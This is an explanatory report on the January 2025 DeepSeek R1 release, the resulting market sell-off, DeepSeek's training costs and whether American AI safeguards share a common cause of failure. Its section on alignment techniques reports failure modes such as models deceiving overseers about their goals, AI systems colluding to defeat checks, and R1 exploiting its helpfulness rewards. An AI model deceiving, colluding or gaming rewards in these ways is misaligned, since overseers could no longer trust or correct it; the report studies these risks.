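# The January 2025 DeepSeek shock as a test of layered AI safeguards

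## What DeepSeek released and how markets reacted

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, released a language model called R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to the best American systems on tests of mathematics, science and programming, and cost a small fraction as much to use. On Monday 27 January, investors sold shares in the companies that supply the AI industry with chips and electricity, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company had before. The market and political reaction to R1, which peaked that Monday, is called the DeepSeek shock.

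The episode bears on AI safety because the United States relied on several protections against the dangers of advanced AI: restrictions on chip sales to China, a lead over Chinese developers that left some time for caution, government safety policy, voluntary commitments by AI companies, and some control over access to the most capable models. In principle these are separate, so one can hold if another fails. The question is whether the release of one cheap and capable model weakened several of them at once.

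### The company and its two models

Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund called High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 as a side project. According to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Liang had been buying Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021, and he set the new company the goal of building artificial general intelligence, a system able to understand or learn tasks as a person does. The chips mattered because they supply compute, the processing power needed to train or run an AI model. American export controls target compute by restricting the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and some other countries. The Biden administration introduced these controls in 2022 and tightened them a year later.

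In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, the general-purpose model on which it then built R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). It does this through a design called mixture of experts, which divides the network into specialised parts and activates a few at a time. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) the company claimed that V3 was the strongest open-source base model and beat Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses far more parameters per token, on most tests. The design was not new. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) point out in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that Google had used it for translation in 2020 and that DeepSeek had described its own version in January 2024. The V3 report also contained the training-cost figure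 of under six million dollars, which later became famous and covers much less than most readers assumed.

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the type in September 2024 with o1. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how DeepSeek made its own. They began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic that had checkable answers, with no human reasoning to imitate. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. A program scored every attempt for a correct answer and the correct format, and the training algorithm compared each score with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

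advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Over thousands of such steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer as it checked its work and started again more often, but they were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, the team added thousands of examples in a more conversational style and ran further rounds of training.

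Guo and colleagues concluded that this kind of ability depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute, and much less on large amounts of human annotation. Other companies could therefore hope to do the same. They could also use R1 itself, because DeepSeek released it with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the model's numerical parameters. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) invited users to sell products based on R1 and to use it for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one.

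### Close to o1, at a fraction of the price

DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed "on par with OpenAI-o1". Guo and colleagues published percent-correct scores that mostly support this, though R1 trails o1 on some benchmarks.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
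| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Software engineering | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics but scored somewhat lower in science and far lower in factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so it did not test the two models under the same conditions. DeepSeek removed training text that overlapped word for word with test questions, but it acknowledged that paraphrases could have remained, which might have inflated the scores on older tests.

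Outside evaluations, however, also found R1 comparable to o1. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after adjustment for length and formatting. A researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, judged R1 to be on par with o1 on benchmarks.

R1's price set it apart. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (the text a user sends) and $2.19 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares this with $15 and $60 for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, and VentureBeat gives the same prices for o1 itself. Both the input and output prices were about 27 times R1's. OpenAI's GPT-4o, at $2.50 and $10, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $3 and $15, also cost more than R1, even though they lacked o1's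 reasoning training.

Price per token is an incomplete measure, since reasoning models differ in how many tokens they use to reach an answer. But R1 would have had to use 27 times as many tokens as its competitor to cancel out its 27-fold price advantage. The low price also did not depend on DeepSeek continuing to offer it. Taboga notes that any hosting company can offer a model with open weights, so the price depends on what it costs to rent chips.

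### From release to sell-off

People in the industry noticed DeepSeek well before investors did. According to Semafor, specialists had been watching the company with admiration for most of a year. More than two weeks before the sell-off, and before R1's release, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told Semafor that DeepSeek's success was the AI industry's "Sputnik moment".

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, the day Donald Trump began his second term as president. That week Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. The change of administration is a rival explanation for some of what followed. In the same week, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a joint venture to build computing infrastructure. *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025) puts its planned spending at at least $100 billion, and perhaps as much as $500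 billion, over four years. Even the lower figure was far more than DeepSeek's claimed training cost.

The mood changed over the weekend of 25 and 26 January. By Monday, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. Mok reports that it ranked first among free apps in the United States and 51 other countries.

Selling started in Asia on Monday, where the Japanese investor SoftBank lost 8.3%, and moved through Europe, where the chip-equipment maker ASML fell 7%. In New York Nvidia dropped by almost 17%. Its loss of $593 billion, as reported in The Kathmandu Post's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025), was the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. The previous record was less than half as large and also belonged to Nvidia, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*. Power companies such as Vistra and Constellation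 Energy, whose shares had soared on the expectation that data centres would need ever more electricity, fell sharply too. Across chips, power and infrastructure the losses came to more than $1 trillion, by the count in The Express Tribune's *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025). (Published figures differ a little: Mok has Nvidia down 18% and $589 billion.)

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, gives the most careful account of these movements. He measured returns from 24 to 27 January.

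| Index or company | Change, 24–27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Tencent | +1.4% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

Taboga compares closing prices on the first and last day of the window, and 24 January was a Friday, so the table shows only one day of trading. He warns that these are unadjusted returns, not estimates of a causal effect. Companies were reporting earnings at the time, and he did not try to separate the effect of R1 from other news. Because that news could have pushed prices in either direction, he does not treat the falls as even an upper limit on R1's effect.

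Shares in Meta and Amazon, which buy chips in very large numbers, held steady or rose while shares in chip sellers fell sharply. A general loss of confidence in technology would not explain that difference. Taboga and most commentators at the time gave an explanation that does fit. If a leading model could be trained and run for far less than analysts had assumed, then their forecasts of chip sales were too high.

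Some people immediately saw a gap in that inference. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said on 28 January that lower compute needs would cut chip revenue only if demand for AI stayed the same, and that cheaper models might well raise it. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, found a similar view on Wall Street, where people called the reaction overdone. By Mok's figures, Nvidia's shares rose about 9% on the Tuesday, recovering a little under half of their loss. The sceptics looked right over the following year. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. These figures do not show what would have happened without R1, but investors who sold because they expected demand for chips to shrink were wrong.

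### Why prices moved a week late

Almost everything relevant was available to investors by 20 January, when DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in December, and R1's weights, scores and prices were on its website from the first day. Yet the large market falls came five trading days after the release. American markets were closed on 20 January for a public holiday and had four full sessions before the falls.

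Drawing on market commentary, Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for adoption figures and third-party analyses to circulate. By the weekend, investors had more than DeepSeek's own claims to go on, because outsiders had tried R1 and downloads were climbing. Sherwood News' *A quick and dirty timeline of the market’s DeepSeekFreak* (2025) dates the shift to that weekend, when influential people in American technology became convinced that R1 threatened the strategy of the big US companies. Fortune (2025) quoted one of them, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called it "one of the most amazing and impressive breakthroughs".

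Andreessen also called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a phrase that caught on. Hetzner (2025) reported it on the morning of the sell-off in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*. Sputnik, which the Soviet Union put into orbit in October 1957, was the first artificial satellite and did little more than transmit a radio signal. *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025), published by Andreessen's own firm, recounts how fear of falling behind led the US government to launch an expensive crash programme, and how Americans landed on the moon twelve years after Sputnik. The comparison therefore implies both that the country has been overtaken and that it should speed up.

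Semafor says the words of Andreessen and others panicked investors. This is plausible but hard to establish, because the App Store ranking and the outside analyses reached the same people over the same weekend. Semafor adds that selling was the opposite of the response Lehane had wanted when he used the phrase. No new technical result that would explain Nvidia's 17% fall appeared between Friday's close and Monday's opening. The change was in how many people believed the results already published and what they thought those results implied.

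Froman (2025) recounts in *DeepSeek* that by the end of that week people were asking whether Nvidia and the wider American AI industry were overvalued, whether export controls had failed or even backfired, and whether the United States could count on staying ahead. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, also records the reply that this was an overreaction, since DeepSeek might have used more money and compute than it admitted. A fall in Nvidia's share price does not in itself reduce safety. But all three doubts rested on the premise that R1 had shown a leading model to need far less compute than previously thought, and if that premise was wrong or exaggerated, the doubts were weaker than they seemed in January.

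## What it means for safeguards to fail together

The doubts that R1 raised about Nvidia, export controls and the American lead all rested on one premise. Safety engineers see a similar problem in machinery when protections that look separate depend on the same thing. Nuclear engineers have studied this problem since at least 1975, when a US government study of reactor accidents discussed how a single cause could defeat backup equipment. Their terms and arithmetic apply fairly well to AI policy, with some adjustments.

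### Layers, common causes and cascades

Layered protection, or defence in depth, means using several safeguard layers against the same harm, so that one can hold if another fails. Engineers often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes are the conditions under which a layer fails, and an accident happens only if the holes line up.

Suppose a plant has four cooling pumps but needs only one. If a bearing seizes in one pump, that gives no reason to revise the probability that another will fail, so such failures are independent. If all four pumps run on the same electricity supply and it fails, they all stop. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared weakness disables several safeguards. In a cascade, the failure of one safeguard causes the next to fail. For example, the first pump might burst and soak the motor of the second, which shorts out and starts a fire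 that destroys the other two.

An inspector who arrives afterwards finds four failed pumps whether the cause was the power cut or the cascade. To tell which it was, she has to ask whether the other three pumps would have kept working if the first one had. They would have in the cascade, but not in the power cut. Separate electricity supplies protect against the power cut, and walls between the pumps protect against the cascade.

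Ignoring a shared power supply can make an estimate of risk far too low. In lecture slides on dependent failures, Zio (2025) considers a system of parallel components that each fail with a probability of 0.2. If the failures are independent, a designer needs 15 components to push the probability that they all fail below one in ten billion. But if all 15 run on one power supply that fails with a probability of one in 100,000, the system cannot be more reliable than the supply, and the true probability of failure is about 300,000 times the calculated one.

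Many common causes are harder to spot than a power cable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) splits such a failure into a root cause, which makes components fail, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. In its example, a plant has poor control over its written procedures, and a wrongly set switch disables one valve. The same poor control could disable a second valve through a different fault, such as badly installed packing, so checking the second valve's switch is not enough to show that the valve works. The failures also need not happen at the same moment, as long as they fall within or near the period for which the equipment has to work. Both points matter for AI safeguards, because a government order and a company's promise would weaken in different ways and perhaps months apart.

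After one component fails, NRC analysts assess risk by estimating the chance that the same cause could have disabled the others, even if the others passed every test. Establishing whether one cause actually disabled several safeguards takes more evidence.

The NRC uses "common cause" for links such as shared design or maintenance, and classes a shared electricity supply separately, as dependence on a support system. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses the term slightly more broadly, for any underlying problem, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, that makes failures highly correlated. The broader sense suits policy better, because the suspected weakness in the DeepSeek case is a support system that the safeguards share.

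### The beta-factor model

Nuclear reliability engineers have a simple way to put numbers on shared failures, called the beta-factor model. Suppose that each of n layers fails with probability q, and that a share b of those failures (the beta factor) comes from causes that strike every layer at once. All the layers can then fail by two routes. A shared cause strikes with probability bq. Otherwise each layer has to fail by itself, with probability (1 − b)q, and the chance that all n do so is that number raised to the power n. Adding the two gives

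P(all fail) ≈ bq + ((1 − b)q)^n

The sum is very slightly too high, because it double-counts the rare case in which both things happen.

Take four layers that each fail with probability 0.2. If they are independent, they all fail with probability 0.2^4 = 0.0016, or 1 in 625. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, b is 0.1, and

P(all fail) ≈ 0.1 × 0.2 + (0.9 × 0.2)^4 = 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.021

That is about 1 in 48. The risk is 13 times higher, although each layer is just as reliable as before. Here is the same calculation for other values of b.

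| Share of failures with a common cause (b) | Probability that all four layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 |
| 0.01 | 0.0035 |
| 0.1 | 0.021 |
| 0.3 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.2 |

With b at 0.1, nearly all the risk comes from the first term, which does not depend on the number of layers, so extra layers barely help. Going from four layers to ten would cut the risk from 0.021 to 0.020, whereas with independent layers it would fall from 1 in 625 to about 1 in ten million. Halving b would roughly halve the risk.

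One layer's failure is also stronger evidence that the others have failed when the layers share causes of failure. If the four layers are independent and one has failed, the chance that the other three have failed too is only 0.8%. With b at 0.1, it is about 10%.

The model is crude because a shared cause in it disables either every layer or none. The NRC uses a more detailed version, the alpha-factor method, which gives separate weights to causes that disable two components, three components and so on. Reactor engineers can estimate these weights from a database of past failures. Nobody has such a database for AI policy, so the 0.1 above is only an illustration.

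### Whether AI safety techniques share their weaknesses

According to Foom, an online magazine, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all said in safety documents that they intend to use defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the technical methods available to such companies would in fact fail separately. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Where AI safety lies between these extremes depends on how far the techniques share failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Dung and Mai looked at seven:

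- **Cost:** developers refuse to pay the "safety tax", which is the loss of performance or the extra expense that a technique brings.
- **Capability:** AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- **Deception:** models learn early in their development to pretend that they share human goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat a method that uses one of them to check another.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
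- **Evaluation:** judging an answer turns out to be not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

They then went through seven techniques and judged which of these conditions could defeat each one.

| Technique | How it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | Everything except cost and collusion |
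| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, following written principles | Everything except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Everything except cost |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Everything except deception; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
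| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, and a stronger system learns from the result | Cost, generalisation |

(Dung and Mai are gloomier in their text than in their summary table, which the table above follows. They write that iterated amplification may also be prone to deception and collusion, and they count capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI.)

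The three techniques that are cheap and easy to add to current models share almost all their failure modes. All three rely on the same training process and on somebody's ability to judge answers, so combining them gives much less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Together they cover almost every failure mode except generalisation, which threatens every technique on the list but Scientist AI.

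The techniques with the fewest weaknesses are also the expensive ones, and Dung and Mai expect private AI companies to avoid them for fear of falling behind. If they are right, competition both weakens each layer and pushes developers towards the group of techniques that fail together, which raises b in the beta-factor model.

McDermid and colleagues describe a similar weakness in proposals to use one AI system to confirm that another is safe. Two models that learned from the same data probably have similar limitations, so the second may miss what is wrong with the first.

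Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it consists of reasoned judgements, not experiments. They say which conditions could defeat a technique but give no probabilities, so their table can't be used to calculate a beta factor. Their work makes it plausible that AI safeguards overlap more than they seem to, but it leaves out governance, so it doesn't show whether export controls and company promises overlap.

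When Foom presented the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that correlations of this kind do not matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make otherwise unrelated failures coincide. The article's author accepted the criticism. For example, suppose four independent layers each let through one attack in five. Someone who attacks blindly needs about 625 attempts on average to get past all four. Someone who can see which layer stopped an attempt, and can reuse whatever worked against the earlier ones, needs about five attempts per layer, or 20 in total.

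The commenter goes a little too far, because a shared weakness still makes the attacker's job easier. But a finding that layers fail independently in ordinary use is little evidence that they will do so when someone is looking for a way through. The argument doesn't require that DeepSeek aimed R1 at American safeguards. The problem could also be political, if people who already disliked several safeguards used one event against all of them.

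### How a belief can act as a common cause

Safeguards can fail together when they depend on the same thing, which may be a cable or a maintenance crew for pumps and a belief for policies. A testing requirement lasts only while the people in charge of it think it is worth the drawbacks, including delay. How much delay they will accept depends on how far ahead of their rivals they think they are.

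In a hypothetical case, a government review delays each new model by one month, the company's own safety testing delays it by two months, and a check on who may use it delays it by a week. The people responsible for each safeguard will accept a delay of up to a quarter of the American lead. If they think the lead is twelve months, their limit is three months and they keep all three safeguards. If they later think it is three months, the limit falls to about three weeks, so they drop the review and the testing and keep only the check on users. This can happen without anyone in the company speaking to anyone in government, and even if the lead has not shrunk, because both decisions depend on what people believe about the lead.

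These numbers are invented, and real decisions are messier, but the example shows how one piece of news can weaken several safeguards at once, even when they have different owners. It also shows that the cheapest safeguards are the most likely to last.

A shared belief connects safeguards more loosely than a shared electricity supply does. People hold the belief with different degrees of confidence and can draw opposite conclusions from it. An official who learns that China is close behind might want to relax safety rules at home and tighten export controls at the same time. A power cut can't improve a safeguard, but bad news about the lead over China could strengthen one layer while weakening another. Shared worry is therefore not enough to show that the safeguards failed together.

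### Four layers and what they lean on

Four American safeguards might have failed together in this way:

- **Export controls** limit the compute of Chinese developers.
- **Government oversight** consists of the rules and public bodies through which the US government tests AI systems or makes companies report on them.
- **Company safety commitments** are developers' promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, and to hold back or protect the models that have them.
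- **Control of access to models** means that a developer keeps a model's weights secret and runs it on servers under its control, where it can refuse requests and cut off users.

Unlike the four pumps, these layers do not all do the same job. If an American company builds a dangerous model, the last three apply and export controls are irrelevant. If a Chinese company builds one and publishes the weights, export controls are the only one of the four that could have hindered it. The chance that all four fail is therefore not the chance of a catastrophe, so the formula does not apply directly. But four protections still provide less safety when they share a weakness.

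The US lead is the time by which the best American models precede Chinese models of equal capability. In the NRC's terms, it is a support system rather than a fifth layer. It gives people time to find flaws in a model or block a dangerous request but does neither itself, just as electricity runs a reactor's cooling pumps but does not itself cool anything.

Officials use export controls to preserve the US lead in AI, but the controls also depend on belief in that lead, as argued below. If the controls failed first and the lead shrank as a result, the other safeguards might weaken in turn. That would be a cascade through the safeguards' shared support, and it would look very much like a common-cause failure.

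Race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries in which delay means losing. It is not a layer either, because it protects against nothing, but it can shape how news about the lead influences decisions. Someone who hears that China is six months behind could respond by seeking an agreement with China or by improving security at American laboratories. If they see AI development as a race, the obvious response is to go faster and drop whatever causes delay. Race framing therefore resembles the NRC's coupling factor, the condition that exposes several components to the same cause.

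### The argument in five premises

The case that the DeepSeek shock made supposedly separate safeguards fail together goes as follows:

1. The four layers are separate on paper.
2. Each of them leans on the belief that the United States has a large lead, which rests on scarce chips.
3. R1 weakened that belief.
4. The layers then weakened.
5. They weakened because the belief did.

If all five premises are true, the layers had a common cause of failure, and anyone who counted them as four separate safeguards overestimated how much protection the layers gave.

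"On paper" in the first premise means that the layers have different rules, work in different ways and mostly answer to different people. The separation is imperfect because the president has a large say over both export controls and federal oversight, so an election can change both at once for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek.

The theory depends mostly on the second premise, which could easily be true of some layers and false of others. A company that keeps its weights secret protects its revenue as well as the public, so it would have reason to keep them secret whatever it believed about China. The third premise depends on what people came to believe, so it could be true even if R1 cost far more than they thought.

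The fifth premise, about the cause of events, is much harder to establish than the fourth, about their order. A layer that weakened that spring may have weakened because of the new Trump administration, in which case the fourth premise is true of that layer and the fifth is false. Or the government may have relaxed its oversight first and companies followed, which would be a cascade and would call for a different remedy.

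The argument can also succeed in part. If the premises hold for two layers and fail for the other two, the safeguards were less independent than they looked, but R1 did not cause all four to fail.

### What counts as weakened

Almost every AI policy had critics after January 2025, so the fourth premise needs a stricter test than criticism. It must also distinguish two kinds of loss. A layer loses political support when people with authority over it repeal it, relax it or stop defending it. It loses effect when it prevents less of what it was meant to prevent.

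| Layer | Loss of political support | Loss of actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Officials or legislators loosen the rules or decline to enforce them | The rules hold Chinese developers back less, because they get more chips or need fewer |
| Government oversight | The government repeals or narrows a requirement, or cuts the body that applies it | Officials test fewer models or learn less about them before release |
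| Company safety commitments | A company deletes a promise, loosens it or adds a competitor clause | A company releases a model with less testing or protection than its earlier policy required |
| Control of access to models | Officials or leading developers come to favour publishing the weights of highly capable models | People can get similar abilities from a model whose developer cannot refuse or monitor them |

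A competitor clause lets a company relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without them. A commitment loses some support as soon as the company adds such a clause, because the commitment becomes conditional. The clause has no practical effect until the company uses it.

One kind of loss often occurs without the other. Congress could keep backing chip controls that smugglers have made useless, and a company could delete a promise but keep testing its models as before. A single open-weight release can remove much of the effect of access control without any change in American policy or opinion.

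This report compares each layer with its position just before 20 January 2025. A decision against a layer by the people in charge of it counts as a loss of support, but a columnist's doubts do not. "Weakened" also covers partial losses, whereas a layer in the beta-factor model either works or fails. A layer can also gain support. If officials tightened export controls after R1, those controls gained political support, even if R1 had shown that they held China back less than people had thought.

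## What the six-million-dollar training figure measured

The headline number of the DeepSeek shock was six million dollars, supposedly the cost of building a model as good as America's best. The third premise, that R1 weakened belief in an American lead resting on scarce chips, draws much of its support from this number. DeepSeek had calculated it for V3, not R1, and the paragraph reporting it states that earlier research is excluded.

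### The arithmetic

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates the figure by multiplying the hours the company's chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, with the same computing power but slower connections between chips.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
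| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The hours fit the hardware DeepSeek described, since 2,048 chips running day and night would complete them in about 57 days. But nobody paid this sum. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* points out that DeepSeek did not rent the servers and that this was not its only training run. A rental price is a reasonable way to charge a project for its use of chips, but someone has to buy the chips before the project can use them.

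DeepSeek excluded from the figure its earlier research and its ablation experiments, trial runs that change one part of a design to see how much it matters. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee puts the number of experiments before the final run in the hundreds. The researchers Heim and Huang, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, add staff, data and infrastructure to the missing costs. A less obvious omission is the training of an early R1-type model, which supplied reasoning examples for V3's final tuning. The 5,000 chip-hours for that tuning would hardly have been enough to train the R1-type model as well.

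Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) give a rough idea of the missing amount in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They estimate that a model's total computing, including experiments and failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, and that research staff account for 29% to 49% of the total cost. By those ratios, V3 would have cost between $9 million and $44 million to develop. The ratios come mostly from American models and salaries, so they may not suit a company in Hangzhou, but they give the right order of magnitude for an ordinary project of this size.

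### How V3 saved compute

The computation needed to train a model on each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses for that token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B uses all 405 billion, so it needs about 11 times as much computation per token.

This saving is hard to achieve in practice. A routing component scores V3's specialised parts, the experts, and sends each token to the eight that score highest. If the router keeps favouring the same few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while others sit idle. Developers usually penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly relied on a correction b for each expert instead:

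chosen experts = the eight with the highest (score + b)

After each training step, the program lowers the correction b for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Suppose one expert scores 0.70 with a correction of −0.05, and another scores 0.67 with a correction of +0.02. The second ranks higher, at 0.69 against 0.65. The correction affects only which experts are chosen, and the model still weights each chosen expert's output by its original score.

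DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with eight-bit numbers instead of sixteen-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so one very large value can force coarse rounding on every number that shares its scale. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale to limit this. The H800 loses precision when it adds up long lists of eight-bit products, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one test. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek moved the running totals to more precise circuits every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the sixteen-bit version's.

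The experts are spread across many machines, so without further work the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that lets chips calculate on one batch while exchanging data from another. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines. These measures mattered more on H800s than they would have on H100s, because the H800's connections are slower.

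Compressed attention memory saves money mainly after training. As a language model writes, it uses stored "keys" and "values" for every earlier token, so the store grows with the conversation. V3 shrinks the information for each token to a short vector, stores it with a small record of position, and reconstructs the keys and values from the vector. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the memory saving at about 93%, which helps to explain R1's low price. Patel and colleagues regard the compression as a key innovation but are less impressed by the eight-bit arithmetic, which they say leading American laboratories had used for some time.

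### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek trained R1 from the finished V3 base model, so R1's cost is in addition to V3's. Scoring R1-Zero's attempts at a problem against each other took less compute than the usual method, PPO, which trains a second network to predict scores. DeepSeek also didn't use a neural network to judge the reasoning, partly because models learn to exploit such a network's flaws and partly because retraining it takes compute. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, so it generated about 5.3 million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long.

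For R1 itself, the team ran a first round of reinforcement learning, had the resulting model answer many more questions, and kept the correct answers. That gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the team added 200,000 on other subjects such as writing and factual questions. They trained the model on these examples, then ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Only the last 400 steps rewarded general helpfulness and harmlessness, because the model began to exploit those rewards when they were used for longer.

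DeepSeek gave no cost for any of this until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1*. Training took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1, each on 512 H800s, and producing the examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent. This again leaves out preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a smaller model. The figures for V3 and R1 add up to about $5.9 million.

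The new figure settled one disagreement, if DeepSeek reported it honestly. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek withheld R1's compute figure because disclosing it would reveal more chips than the company admitted to having. But training R1 took only 512 chips and about 12 days. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had guessed better in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he wrote two days after the sell-off that R1 was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, so for a while several companies could afford to make good reasoning models.

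### American models on the same basis

Estimates of GPT-4's training cost depend heavily on the accounting method. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final run cost $40 million, counting electricity and the value the chips lost during training, but that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Stanford's AI Index, which Taboga cites, gives $79 million, based on rental prices. DeepSeek's figure also uses a rental price, so it should be compared with the $79 million estimate. By that measure, GPT-4 cost 14 times as much as V3. Comparing the purchase price for GPT-4 with the rental price for V3 would give a ratio of 143.

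| Model | Final training run, $ million | Multiple of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 79 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 170 | 30 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 192 | 34 |

These gaps are large, but GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and public rental prices tend to overstate the costs of companies that own their chips. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to V3 in date and ability, and according to Amodei it cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, it cost about five times as much as V3. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the number, and Amodei did not explain how he calculated it. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* repeats the popular claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which still looks greatly exaggerated next to Amodei's figure. It would put those models at about $280 million each, more than any in the table.

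### Fifty thousand chips

In an analysis published on 31 January, Patel and colleagues said they believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more of the weaker H20s on order. They estimated its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were most confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

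The estimate rests on SemiAnalysis's own tracking of the chip supply, which outsiders can't easily check, and people soon gave conflicting versions of it. Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, cited 50,000 H100s. Heim and Huang mention a reported 50,000 H800s. Amodei first said in interviews that the chips were H100s, then corrected this to a mixture of chip types and added that nobody could be certain the report was true. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with export controls, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek having 10,000 H100s.

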